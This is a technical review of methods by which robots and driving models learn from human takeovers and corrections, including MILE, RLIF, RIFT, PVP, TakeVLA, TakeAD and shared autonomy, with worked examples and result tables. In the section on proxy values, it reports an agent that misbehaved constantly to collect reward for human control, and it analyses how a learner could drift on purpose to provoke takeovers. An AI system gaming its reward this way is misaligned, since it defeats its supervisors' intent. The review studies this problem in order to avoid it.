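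The model has three parts. The first is the action a that the person would take if they had control. Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in state s, where higher is better (unlike the scores in Expert Intervention Learning). The person chooses a by the noisy-rational model with a rationality level of 1, so the probability π_h(a | s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)).

The second part is the person's estimate of what the robot will do next, π̂(a′ | s), which is the probability they give each action it might take. They need an estimate because they have to decide whether to take over before they see the action.

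The third part is a *probit* rule, a standard model of yes-or-no decisions. It gives the probability of a takeover as

P(takeover | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Here E[Q(s, a′)] is the value the person expects from the robot's action, averaged over π̂, and c is the effort of stepping in. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50 percent and 2 becomes about 98 percent. The person is likely to take over when their own action is worth more than the one they expect from the robot by clearly more than c.

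To put invented numbers on the glass example, suppose a spill loses 10 points, knocking over an empty glass loses 2, and the effort c is 1. The person would avoid the glass, and thinks the robot has a 30 percent chance of hitting it.

| Glass | Chance of a hit, in the person's estimate | Expected loss | Probability of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30% | 3 | Φ(2) = 98% |
| Empty | 30% | 0.6 | Φ(−0.4) = 34% |
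| Full | 5% | 0.5 | Φ(−0.5) = 31% |

In the last row, the person cares just as much about the water but trusts the robot more, and they step in about as rarely as they would for an empty glass. A learner that saw only the takeovers could not tell whether the person trusted the robot or didn't care about the water.

### Learning from takeovers and their absence

The learner knows neither the values Q nor the person's estimate of the robot. But under the noisy-rational model, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in the logarithms of their probabilities:

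Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s)

Korkmaz and Bıyık can therefore write the takeover rule entirely in terms of policies, and the learner needs no separate reward function. It trains two neural networks, one for the person's policy and one for the person's estimate of the robot. Training goes as follows:

1. The robot acts, and the computer records every step, including whether the person had control.
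2. For every step, the learner calculates the probability of a takeover, averaged over the actions the person might have preferred.
3. One loss penalizes the learner for giving a low probability to what happened, whether that was a takeover or none. It adjusts both networks.
4. For steps under human control, a second loss penalizes the learner for giving a low probability to the person's action. It adjusts only the policy.
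5. The learner minimizes the average of the two losses. It then discards the estimate of the robot and acts on the policy it has learned for the person.

Steps without a takeover give the learner evidence about states where no human action was recorded. If the person watched the robot approach a cup slowly and did nothing, the learner makes slow approaches more probable in its policy, though it doesn't have to treat them as the best option.

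However, the learner can also explain the absence of a takeover by changing its estimate of what the person expected the robot to do. For continuous actions, neither loss compares this estimate with what the robot did, so the estimate could become too favorable or too harsh without penalty. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume people have an accurate picture of the robot.

MILE was tested on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft and using a robot arm to open a drawer, insert a peg and press a button. With one round of 15 episodes, it had the best result, or tied for the best, on every task. The other methods included HG-DAgger, the weighting methods of Mandlekar and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, and RLIF, which treats takeovers as negative reward. In a longer test on the drawer and peg tasks, MILE matched the simulated expert's success rate after 10 rounds of one episode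 each, and then exceeded it.

These comparisons favor MILE in two ways. The simulated supervisor used MILE's own rule to decide when to take over, so the rule MILE assumes was correct by construction. The other methods also normally start from full demonstrations, but they had none here. When Korkmaz and Bıyık supplied some for the drawer task, the methods that copy actions became competitive with MILE, though they leveled off at about the expert's success rate.

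In another test, a person supervised a real robot arm, replacing the simulated supervisor and its rule. The robot had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, with three episodes per round. After four rounds, MILE succeeded 80 percent of the time, while the other methods hardly improved. In a study with 10 further participants on the same task, people were in control about 30 to 40 percent of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

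### When the assumed rule is wrong

Suppose the person's action is 2 points better than the one they expect from the robot, but stepping in takes 3 points of effort, perhaps because the controls are across the room. They will take over 16 percent of the time, since Φ(2 − 3) is 0.16. A learner that assumes an effort of 1 can match this rate only with a difference of 0, because Φ(0 − 1) is also 0.16, so it will rate the robot's action as highly as the person's. If the learner assumes too much effort, it will overestimate how much worse the robot's action is. Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned c by hand in their simulations to keep takeovers below 30 percent.

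MILE's rule may also be the wrong kind of rule, because it depends on the current state, whereas people seem to judge a robot over several seconds. Teegavarapu and colleagues analyzed takeovers by eight people and found that the robot had stopped getting closer to success before a takeover, although its action was about as good, relative to the best one available, as at other times. They therefore propose a rule in which the probability of a takeover depends only on whether the value of the state has risen by at least some threshold over the last k steps.

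On data not used to fit it, this rule caught 61 percent of the steps with takeovers, compared with 45 percent for a rule based on how bad the current action was. But only 17.5 percent of the steps it flagged were takeovers, so most of what makes people step in at a particular moment remains unexplained. The participants were also told to take over when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may explain part of the finding.

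A wrong rule for when people take over can also mislead researchers who use simulated people to compare methods. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six learning methods on two tasks, then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors. With the progress rule, the six methods ranked exactly as they had with real people. The rule based on bad actions favored HG-DAgger, and takeovers at random moments made a method that had done poorly with real people look better. The study did not test MILE's rule, which also accounts for effort and for the person's estimate of the robot.

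*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) provides further evidence that history matters, using data from 120 people who supervised the shape-placing robot. It compares two models that predict whether and when someone will step in. The model that followed seven features of the robot's motion over time generally did better than the one that used only the path's efficiency. Adding the timing of a takeover also improved a learner's guess of the intended hole when the learner was otherwise given only where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first pushed it. Timing did not help when the data included the very last takeovers, or when the learner was given where the person let go.

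### Mistaken beliefs

A person may also have the right goal but misunderstand the situation. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomized experiment with 211 people. Participants helped plan routes across a grid for a character called Elfie, who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Some read that the ground was stable, and others read that it was slippery, so Elfie might slide off an edge. The goal was the same for both groups, and no participant saw Elfie walk.

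Participants gave feedback in three ways. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a planned route, and placed obstacles that stopped Elfie partway and forced a new plan. In all three, people who believed the ground was slippery favored routes farther from the edges. The change in belief shifted feedback by about 0.6 standard deviations on maps that showed grass and 0.3 on maps that showed ice. The instructions also had an effect that the measured beliefs didn't explain, so some participants may have done what they thought the instructions called for.

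These beliefs were about the ground. Shaheen and colleagues cite Dandekar and colleagues (2025), who found that beliefs about what an agent can do also influence which behavior people prefer. Both kinds of mistake could affect takeovers. A supervisor who wrongly believes that the road is icy may grab the wheel at a drift they would ignore on dry asphalt. A learner that assumes the supervisor knows the road is dry will then infer that they hate being off center. Switching to another kind of feedback wouldn't help, since the three kinds in the experiment shifted in much the same way.

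### Late takeovers

Even if the learner has the right rule, it gets human actions only once people step in, which is often late. In the data from 120 people, only 6.5 percent of first takeovers came before the robot had covered 70 percent of its path.

Suppose a car approaches a stopped truck at 10 meters per second. A driver who starts braking 3 seconds away has 30 meters to stop and needs a deceleration of about 1.7 meters per second squared. A supervisor who takes over 1 second away has 10 meters and needs 5 meters per second squared. A learner that copies the takeover learns to brake hard at 10 meters, but it has no human action to copy for the 20 meters before that. It may stop in time at every obstacle but get much too close before braking.

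*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a vehicle that veers off course toward a tree. If the supervisor steps in just before the crash, the vehicle learns to avoid trees but not to stay on course. To measure the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three data sets of equal size that differed in how late a programmed expert took over. The average reward fell from 4,165 with the shortest delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with the longest. The timing of takeovers is only part of the problem. Human supervisors of a simulated car in the same paper sometimes failed to react, and at other times saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would correct it.

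Late takeovers make it harder to tell which earlier actions were at fault. Zhu and colleagues found that the 30 steps before each takeover held a mixture of good and bad driving, so labeling all of them bad worked poorly. They instead ask the supervisor afterward how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had already happened or that nobody could prevent. The learner uses these ratings to compare stretches of driving. If a supervisor with a tolerance of 3 took over during one stretch, and a supervisor with a tolerance of 2 did not take over during another, the first stretch must have been worse. If the tolerances are reversed, the comparison is inconclusive. From many such comparisons, the learner estimates how bad each action is, then trains a policy that copies the human actions and avoids actions estimated to be bad.

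The table shows how often the resulting policies crashed or left their proper lanes in three simulated settings with human supervisors.

| | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 34% | 24% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 30% | 44% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute Expert Intervention Learning's failures on the highway to the way it treats a lack of intervention as approval, which makes it too optimistic when supervisors act late. The problem seems to depend on the setting, because the same method did slightly better than HG-DAgger in the other two settings. Zhu and colleagues' own method needs reasonably accurate ratings from supervisors. When they replaced these ratings with the level of tolerance they had asked for, the failure rate on the highway rose from 34 to 58 percent. They also asked supervisors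 to become more tolerant as the policy improved, so some of the late interventions were deliberate.

### TakeVLA: adding warnings before the takeover

An engineer can also add training labels for the moments before a takeover. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called TakeVLA. (A different group wrote *Physical AI*.) The method starts with SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that takes an image from a front camera, writes a short plan with a reason, and then outputs a path and speed to match.

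The "expert" that takes over is a rule-based program, which has complete information about the simulated traffic. It takes over in three cases:

- The program would slow down behind another vehicle, and the car has failed to do so for 0.5 seconds.
- The car will hit something within 1 second if nothing changes its speed.
- The car is stuck in dense traffic because it has missed its chances to change lanes.

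Each takeover lasts 2.5 seconds, during which the program supplies driving actions and a verbal plan. Gao and colleagues rewrite the plan to make it more urgent and to state the cause. For example, an instruction to slow down behind a vehicle may become an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. They then attach similar warnings to the last second before the takeover. The model learns only the words from that second, because it has no expert driving to copy. The method relies on the model's existing ability to match its driving to its verbal plans.

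In the last stage, the model trains in reconstructions of the recorded situations. It generates eight responses to each, and the training favors those that stay close to the program's path and avoid collisions over two simulated seconds.

The main measure of safety margin is average time-to-collision, the distance to each road user ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing in on it. The driving score combines progress along the route with traffic violations. After one round of training, the results were:

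| Training | Driving score | Routes completed without a violation | Average time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo (baseline) | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| With takeovers | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| With improved verbal labels as well | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| With labels before the takeover as well | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| With practice in reconstructions as well | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

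Takeovers alone accounted for most of the gain in successful routes and made the margin somewhat larger. Warnings before the takeover added 0.46 seconds of margin but hardly changed the success rate. This fits the idea that late takeovers teach a car to escape danger more than to keep away from it. The larger margin doesn't seem to come simply from driving slowly, because the finished model kept up with traffic as well as SimLingo did.

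Gao and colleagues also tested the two parts of the reward in the practice stage, a reward for staying close to the program's path and a penalty for collisions. The margin was 8.16 seconds with both parts and 7.88 seconds without the path reward. Without the collision penalty, it was 7.54 seconds, less than the 7.99 seconds the model had before practice, possibly because a reward based only on matching the program's path trains the model to follow a rescue that begins close to danger. Varying the number of responses per situation from two to eight had less effect, with margins between 8.01 and 8.19 seconds.

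The share of takeovers in the training data also affected driving performance. For the stage before practice, Gao and colleagues tried shares of takeover-related samples from 10 to 100 percent, with SimLingo's original training data making up the rest. The driving score and success rate were best at 20 percent, declined as the share rose further, and were lowest at 100 percent.

After three rounds, the driving score reached 89.72 and the success rate 73.73 percent, but the safety margin had stopped growing after the first round. Gao and colleagues think this is because the program has information about traffic that the front camera cannot see. The takeovers for missed lane changes seem to have helped as well. SimLingo normally depends on a rule that pushes the car forward if it stands still too long. With that rule switched off for both models, the trained model ran out of time on 9.2 percent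 of routes and SimLingo on 12.4 percent.

People may fail to take over because they are distracted, trust the car too much or find the effort too great. None of this applies to a program that takes over by fixed rules, so when it does not take over, the only reason is that none of the three conditions was met. When it does take over, the condition that caused it is always known. Human takeovers come without this information. To write similar warnings for them, an engineer would have to work out what the person was worried about and how long they had waited, and a one-second window might begin well after the mistake.

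## Rewards built from the fact of a takeover

When a person takes over, the learner usually doesn't know why, but it can still use the fact that they did. Researchers have turned this fact into a training signal in three main ways, which would label the lane-edge episode as follows:

| Training signal | The car's rejected action | The supervisor's steering | Driving that nobody interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
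| Takeover penalty | Reward of −1 | Reward of 0 | Reward of 0 |
| Proxy values | Value of −1 | Value of +1 | No label of its own |
| Preference pairs | Worse than the supervisor's action | Better than the car's action | No label of its own |

The takeover penalty applies to the last action the car carried out before the takeover, while proxy values and preference pairs label an action the car proposed and the supervisor overrode.

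### A penalty for each takeover

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The car should learn to avoid the situation rather than to brake late. They also argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. RLIF therefore uses the person's judgment that something went wrong, without copying their correction. The learner finds a better course through reinforcement learning, trying actions and favoring those that lead to more reward.

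RLIF repeats three steps:

1. The learner acts, and the computer records every step, including any under human control.
2. Each step gets a reward of −1 if the person takes over immediately afterward, and 0 otherwise.
3. The learner trains on all the recorded steps to maximize its total reward.

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so a state that leads to a single takeover k steps later has a value of −γ^k. If the car acts 15 times per second and γ is 0.99, the value is about −0.74 two seconds before a takeover and about −0.22 ten seconds before. With enough data, the penalty reaches back to the start of the drift, which avoids the guess that Expert Intervention Learning requires about how many steps to label as bad.

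The recovery gets the same reward as ordinary driving, so hard steering earns nothing extra. But the reward also contains no other information about the task.

The method depends on when people take over. Luo and colleagues assume that

P(takeover | s) = p if Q_ref(s, a_h) > Q_ref(s, a_r) + δ, and 1 − p otherwise

Here Q_ref is the person's judgment of how good an action is, a_h is the action they would take, a_r is the learner's action, and δ is the loss they tolerate. The probability p is close to 1, for example 0.95. The rule allows for a person who judges actions well but drives badly.

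The simulated experts in the main experiments often fit this description. The table shows results with the weakest expert on each of three tasks: turning a pen in a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. A score of 100 matches a strong reference policy.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
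| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Behavior cloning without takeovers scored 54, 44 and 65, so copying a poor expert's corrections was worse than using none. With the best experts, RLIF's lead over HG-DAgger was smaller on all three tasks.

Much of RLIF's success depends on how well the expert judges when to take over. When Luo and colleagues gave the expert a less accurate Q_ref, the learned policy got worse. Yet RLIF still scored 75 on hopping with random takeovers, even though random timing carries no information about mistakes. Some of the learning must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the small data set each run started with.

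Luo and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the learner can fall short of the best policy. Let V* be the best policy's total reward, V_exp that of the person's own actions, and V_ref that of a policy that follows the person's judgment. Then

shortfall ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the learner's actions differ from those of the person or the reference policy. The corresponding limit for DAgger has V* − V_exp in place of the minimum, so a bad driver with good judgment raises DAgger's limit and not RLIF's. A lower limit doesn't prove that RLIF performs better, and the last term can be large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can collect more than 100. A supervisor who tolerates a loss of 0.2 could then allow a shortfall of 20 from that term alone.

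On a real robot with a human operator, RLIF learned to insert a tightly fitting peg in every trial after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95 percent success after seven rounds.

In later tests by Teegavarapu and colleagues, four people supervised RLIF on two simulated tasks, and it failed to learn either one within the 8,000 and 12,000 steps available. The timing assumption may partly explain this, since people tend to take over when progress stalls, not after a single bad action. RLIF can still pass the penalty back to the actual mistake, but it may need more data than a person has time to provide.

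*Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before a takeover. The reward for the last step falls by λ, the one before it by λρ, then λρ², and so on, with ρ at most 1. If λ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, the penalties are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 for the last three steps, counting back from the takeover. The robot also earns a reward for completing the task, and a cap on the penalty keeps frequent takeovers from outweighing that reward. To handle inconsistent supervisors, *GAINS* (2026) has the learner estimate a distribution of possible values for each action instead of a single average.

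### What avoiding takeovers leaves undecided

The reward for completing the task in *Res-HIL* addresses a problem that better timing alone wouldn't solve, which is that a policy can avoid takeovers without completing the task. In the lander example from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a simulated supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground, and RLIF learned never to approach the ground.

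Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

With finitely many states and actions, the frequencies that policies can produce form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and corners like a cut gem, though usually in many more dimensions. If φ(s, a) is the probability of a takeover, a policy's takeover rate is

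I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

This is a linear function of d, so the policies with the fewest takeovers form a *face* of the polytope, which may contain one policy or many. A gem resting on a table works the same way. Height is a linear function of position, and the gem's lowest points may form a single corner, an edge or a whole flat side.

Suppose the supervisor values landing at 100, hovering until time runs out at 0, and crashing at −100. If the supervisor stops only craft that are about to crash, then landing, hovering, and any mixture of the two all avoid takeovers. The face is then an edge with landing at one end and hovering at the other.

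Pronovost and colleagues measure the *informativeness* of a takeover rule by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face:

gap = max (d − d′) · r*

The rule is more informative when the gap is smaller. In the example the gap is 100, ignoring the factor 1 − γ. It falls to zero if the supervisor also stops craft that hover, because only landing remains. A supervisor who takes over whenever the learner departs from the best policy also leaves just one policy, while one who objects to only one action in one state leaves nearly all of them.

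RLIF's reward does not distinguish among the policies on the face. If at least one policy never needs a takeover, the lowest possible takeover rate is zero, so every policy on the face has φ = 0 in every state and action it visits. RLIF's average reward for a step is −φ, so these policies all receive zero reward on every step, and landing scores no higher than hovering. RLIF's underlying reinforcement learning algorithm adds a small bonus for varied actions, which breaks the tie in a way unrelated to the task.

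A reward that penalizes takeovers rules out the actions that trigger them and any earlier action that makes one unavoidable, such as driving toward a wall too fast to stop. A learner can therefore discover from takeovers alone which situations to avoid, as Luo and colleagues claimed, but not what else the supervisor wants.

### Using an earlier policy to break ties

To choose among the policies on the face, Pronovost and colleagues use the policy that the learner started with, π_0, which may come from behavior cloning. Their method, called RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), maximizes

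E Σ γ^t · [ −φ(s_t, a_t) − ω · KL(π ‖ π_0) ]

KL(π ‖ π_0) measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the earlier policy's in the current state, and ω is a small weight. The KL term is the average of log π(a | s) − log π_0(a | s) over the new policy's actions. On the face, where φ is zero, minimizing it means maximizing a reward of log π_0(a | s) plus the usual bonus for varied actions. RLIF is equivalent to the case where π_0 chooses uniformly at random, which makes this reward the same for every action.

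For example, suppose at some height the earlier policy descends with probability 0.6 and hovers with probability 0.05. The logarithms are −0.51 and −3.00. With ω at 0.001, descending scores 0.0025 more per step than hovering, which adds up to at most 0.25 if γ is 0.99. That is less than the penalty for an immediate takeover, but enough to determine whether the policy lands or hovers.

RIFT's policy has no more takeovers than π_0, and fewer unless π_0 already had the minimum. This guarantee does not cover success at the task. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that no tie-breaker suits every task. If the face contains two different policies, some state-action pair occurs more often under one than the other, and the true reward might depend on that difference.

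In the experiments, a simulated supervisor could only press an emergency stop, usually when the learner's action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold. On three simulated tasks, RLIF did well when the threshold was low and the stops were therefore informative. RIFT improved on the earlier policy across the whole range, and its lead was largest when the stops were uninformative and the earlier policy was good. On the landing task, Pronovost and colleagues also varied the supervisor's reliability:

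| Supervisor | RLIF successes | RIFT successes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 62–66% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Stops about 90% of runs needlessly | 67% | 91% |
| Stops about 99% of runs needlessly | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied widely between training runs, as one would expect if chance decides which policy on the face it ends up with.

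Other takeover rules covered only part of the task. When the supervisor objected only to horizontal errors, some of RIFT's craft crashed into the ground, which that rule did not forbid. When the supervisor stopped even approaches that the expert would have made, RIFT learned to descend more slowly and sometimes to circle back for a second attempt. Neither the expert nor the earlier policy had done this.

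If the learner treats a stop as the end of the run, it counts all later reward as lost. In one test, this made the policy prioritize avoiding stops over landing, even though the explicit penalty for a stop was zero. RIFT therefore ends the recording at a stop but still counts the value of the state that follows.

RIFT needs an earlier policy that contains some information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues trained one only to avoid takeovers, so it contained no such information. It landed successfully nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate. An earlier policy that tended to hover could do more harm, because RIFT would favor hovering wherever the supervisor allowed it. A policy cloned mainly from recoveries would presumably lead RIFT to favor hard steering in the same way.

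The other earlier policies in these experiments were weaker copies of the simulated expert, so they already tended toward the right actions. The version of RLIF in the comparison also lacked the recovery steps and starting demonstrations that Luo and colleagues included. No people took part, so it remains unclear how informative real takeovers are by this measure.

### High values for human actions

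The supervisor's own actions can also help show the learner what to do when a penalty alone doesn't. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) tried the obvious approach of giving a reward of +1 for every step under human control. They found that the agent learned nothing useful, however much the human helped, because it could collect the most reward by misbehaving constantly so that the human always kept control.

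Giving the overridden action a reward of −1 was not practical either. The learner needs the state that follows an action to calculate long-run value, but the car never carried out the overridden action, so nobody knows which state would have followed.

Their method, PVP, labels values directly. For each step under human control, it minimizes

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_r) + 1)²

where a_h is the human's action and a_r the learner's overridden proposal. On all recorded steps, it also trains Q(s, a) to match γ · max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state. This spreads the labels to steps where nobody intervened. Ten human steps would earn a total of 10 as rewards, but here the value of each stays near 1, so a longer takeover is no more attractive than a short one.

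The learner may still have an incentive to cause a takeover. Suppose the only labels are at the lane edge, where steering back is worth +1 and going straight is worth −1. A learner with a lookup table will steer back, so being at the edge is worth 1 to it. With γ at 0.99, the step that takes the car to the edge is worth 0.99, and a drift that starts ten steps earlier is worth about 0.90. Staying in the center only postpones this gain, so the best policy under these values is to drift to the edge and steer back. The −1 doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to going straight at the edge, which the learner would no longer do. RLIF would give the same drift a negative value.

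This worst case follows from the formulas, and Peng and colleagues did not observe it. It disappears if the supervisor also drives in the center for a while, because holding straight there then has a value of 1, higher than the 0.99 for drifting. The outcome again depends on whether the human data include ordinary driving.

Teegavarapu and colleagues kept their bonus for human steps out of the long-run value estimate for a similar reason. When they included it on a simple grid, it spread to every state the learner had visited, and the resulting policy got stuck before the goal. In larger simulated tasks, success rates stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 when the bonus was kept out of the estimate, but performance fell as the bonus grew when it was included.

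Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, added behavior cloning on the human's actions to PVP and used the resulting method, PVP4Real, to train real robots. They assume that the human acts optimally and that any robot action the human doesn't override is acceptable. Training took less than 15 minutes, including about 7 minutes of supervision.

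In one task, a robot trained with PVP4Real had to travel down a corridor using camera images. It succeeded in 85 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the type of obstacle, compared with 25 to 60 percent for behavior cloning on a similar amount of human data. In another task, a four-legged robot had to follow a person. When the person turned sharply, which had never happened in training, PVP4Real succeeded in all 20 trials and behavior cloning in none.

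In the corridor, the cloned policy sometimes made unnecessary emergency stops. PVP4Real may have avoided this because of its value labels, or because the human corrected the robot's own mistakes during training. A comparison with HG-DAgger on the same robots would have helped separate these explanations.

### Better than the learner, or good in general?

A preference pair makes a weaker claim than a value of +1. It states only that the human's action was better than the learner's in the same state. The usual training loss is

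−log σ(β · log π(a_h | s) − β · log π(a_r | s))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the noisy-rational model with two options, a rationality level of β, and log π(a | s) as the reward. As with any choice between options that start from the same state, a pair from the lane edge doesn't show whether the lane edge is a good place to be. It also doesn't imply that the human's action was the best one available.

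*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) applies such pairs to states the car never reached. The supervisor sees the car's predicted path for the next second, or ten steps, and takes over if it looks bad. The method then assumes that the human's action would also have been better than the learner's in the first L states of that path.

Suppose the car is half a meter off center and the supervisor steers 5 degrees to the left. If the car had drifted to 0.7 meters off center, the right angle might have been 8 degrees. Copying the 5 degrees there would be a mistake, but it would still be better than going straight. Even that comparison becomes unreliable farther along, because a gentle swerve that clears a parked car from 20 meters away may not help from 5 meters.

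Cai and colleagues prove that the learner's shortfall relative to the human is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε is the remaining training error, δ_pref measures how much the copied pairs differ from what the human would have done in those states, and δ_dist measures how much the states in the pairs differ from those the learner visits. A larger L improves coverage but makes the pairs less accurate. In simulated driving, an L of four steps worked best, and success fell as L increased further.

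Removing parts of the method shows how much the reading of the pairs matters. With a simulated expert, success rates after 10,000 steps were:

| Training signal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs plus cloning of the expert's recorded actions | 81% |
| Cloning of the expert's recorded actions only | 42% |
| Cloning of the expert's action in the predicted states | 36% |
| Preference pairs only | 4% |

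When the learner treated the expert's action in the predicted states as correct instead of just better, success fell from 81 to 36 percent. But the comparisons were nearly useless on their own, presumably because many actions are better than a bad one. The cloning term gives the learner a specific action to imitate, though it also brings back the assumption that the human acted well. Cai and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the expert always knows and demonstrates the optimal correction.

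With human supervisors, the method reached 76 percent success after 10,000 steps, compared with 46 percent for PVP. People controlled 29 percent of the steps, compared with 49 percent for PVP.

Even the assumption that the human's action is better than the robot's is sometimes wrong. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each human action against the robot's action in the same state, and the human's was better in only 52 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the participant. Their scores favor one way of doing the task and may undervalue other good ones. Still, a learner that turned every correction into a preference pair would probably rank the worse action higher in many of them.

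### Preference pairs for a self-driving car

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by replacing the human with a well-informed rule-based program, as TakeVLA also does. The program runs alongside a camera-based driving model and takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if the model's steering differs from its own by more than a set amount. To get more takeovers, the researchers chose types of situation in which the original model drove poorly. They also removed takeovers in which the program itself crashed, left its route or got stuck.

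In each round of training, the model first learns to copy the program, using the original demonstrations and all the takeovers so far. It then trains on preference pairs from the latest takeovers, with the program's action as the better option and the model's most probable action as the worse one. TakeAD uses a version of the loss that is zero when the two actions are the same, so a pair has no further effect once the model's first choice matches the program's.

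Liu and colleagues tested the model on 220 simulated routes, where its own driving determined what happened next:

| Training on takeovers | Driving score | Routes completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| One round, copying only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| One round, preference pairs only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| One round, both | 65.85 | 34.88% |
| Four rounds, both | 71.39 | 40.83% |

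Copying the program's action makes it more likely but does little to make the model's bad action less likely, which may be why the preference pairs raised the success rate further. A fifth round brought no clear gain. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the original model, which cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one.

Although the preference stage used only takeovers, the results give little sign that the model began braking and swerving everywhere. Its score for speed relative to surrounding traffic hardly changed, from 195 before training to 193 after. Its score for smooth driving was only 22.9, about half that of the earlier model on which the team based its design. Liu and colleagues attribute the low score to necessary braking and evasive maneuvers. But it was even lower, at 20.4, before the model trained on any takeovers, so the takeovers probably didn't cause the rough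 driving.

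## Corrections made while sharing control with the robot

In the methods described so far, either the supervisor or the learner has full control at any moment. In *shared autonomy*, both act at once, and the robot's motion combines their inputs. For example, a person might nudge a robot arm while it carries a cup, or a driver might turn the wheel slightly while a lane-keeping system steers. These inputs are corrections rather than takeovers because the learner keeps acting.

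### Input relative to what the robot was doing

*Corrective Shared Autonomy for Addressing Task Variability* (2021) combines the two inputs by adding them:

x = x_n + δy

Here x_n is what the robot would do by itself and δy is the person's adjustment. When a robot sands a surface, for example, the operator may change the force after listening to the sander or looking at the result.

A person's adjustment can be interpreted only together with the robot's own action. Suppose a car adds the driver's steering to its own. If the car is steering 3 degrees right and the driver wants to steer 1 degree left, the driver has to add 4 degrees left. A learner that copied this input would steer four times as far left as the driver wanted. In a takeover, the driver would steer 1 degree left.

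Similarly, the force a person applies depends on both what the person wants and how stiff the robot is. Many robot arms that work near people use *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its planned path. Holding a cup 10 centimeters below the path takes 10 newtons if the spring's stiffness is 100 newtons per meter, and 20 newtons if it is 200.

### Better by more than the effort

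A correction also reveals less about the person's goal than a full demonstration would. Let ξ_R be the path the robot planned, ξ_H the corrected path, and R the person's reward for a path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use the noisy-rational model and assume that effort grows with the square of the change. A person who chose perfectly would then correct the robot only if

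R(ξ_H) − R(ξ_R) > λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²

where λ is how much they mind the effort. The corrected path is better than the planned one by more than the effort of correcting it, but it need not be the path the person wants most.

Suppose a robot carries a cup 20 centimeters higher than a person wants, and the person lowers it by p centimeters. If the penalty for the remaining height error is (20 − p)² and the penalty for effort is p², the total is smallest when p is 10, so the person lowers the cup only halfway. A learner that treated the corrected path as a demonstration would therefore overestimate the height the person wants by 10 centimeters. It could avoid this error by inferring only that the corrected path is better than the original.

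### Learning from a push

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, turned this comparison into a method that works while the robot is still moving. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the cup's height and its distance from a laptop. F(ξ) is the list of feature totals along a path, and θ is the list of weights. At each moment when the person pushes, the robot does the following:

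1. It deforms its planned path in the direction of the push: ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U.
2. It calculates how the deformation changes the features: F(ξ_H) − F(ξ_R).
3. It updates the weights: θ ← θ + α[F(ξ_H) − F(ξ_R)].
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows it.

In the first step, U contains the force at the moment of the push and zeros at all other times. The matrix A spreads the change to neighboring points, and μ sets the size of the change. The path moves like an elastic band pulled sideways at one point, while its start and goal stay fixed.

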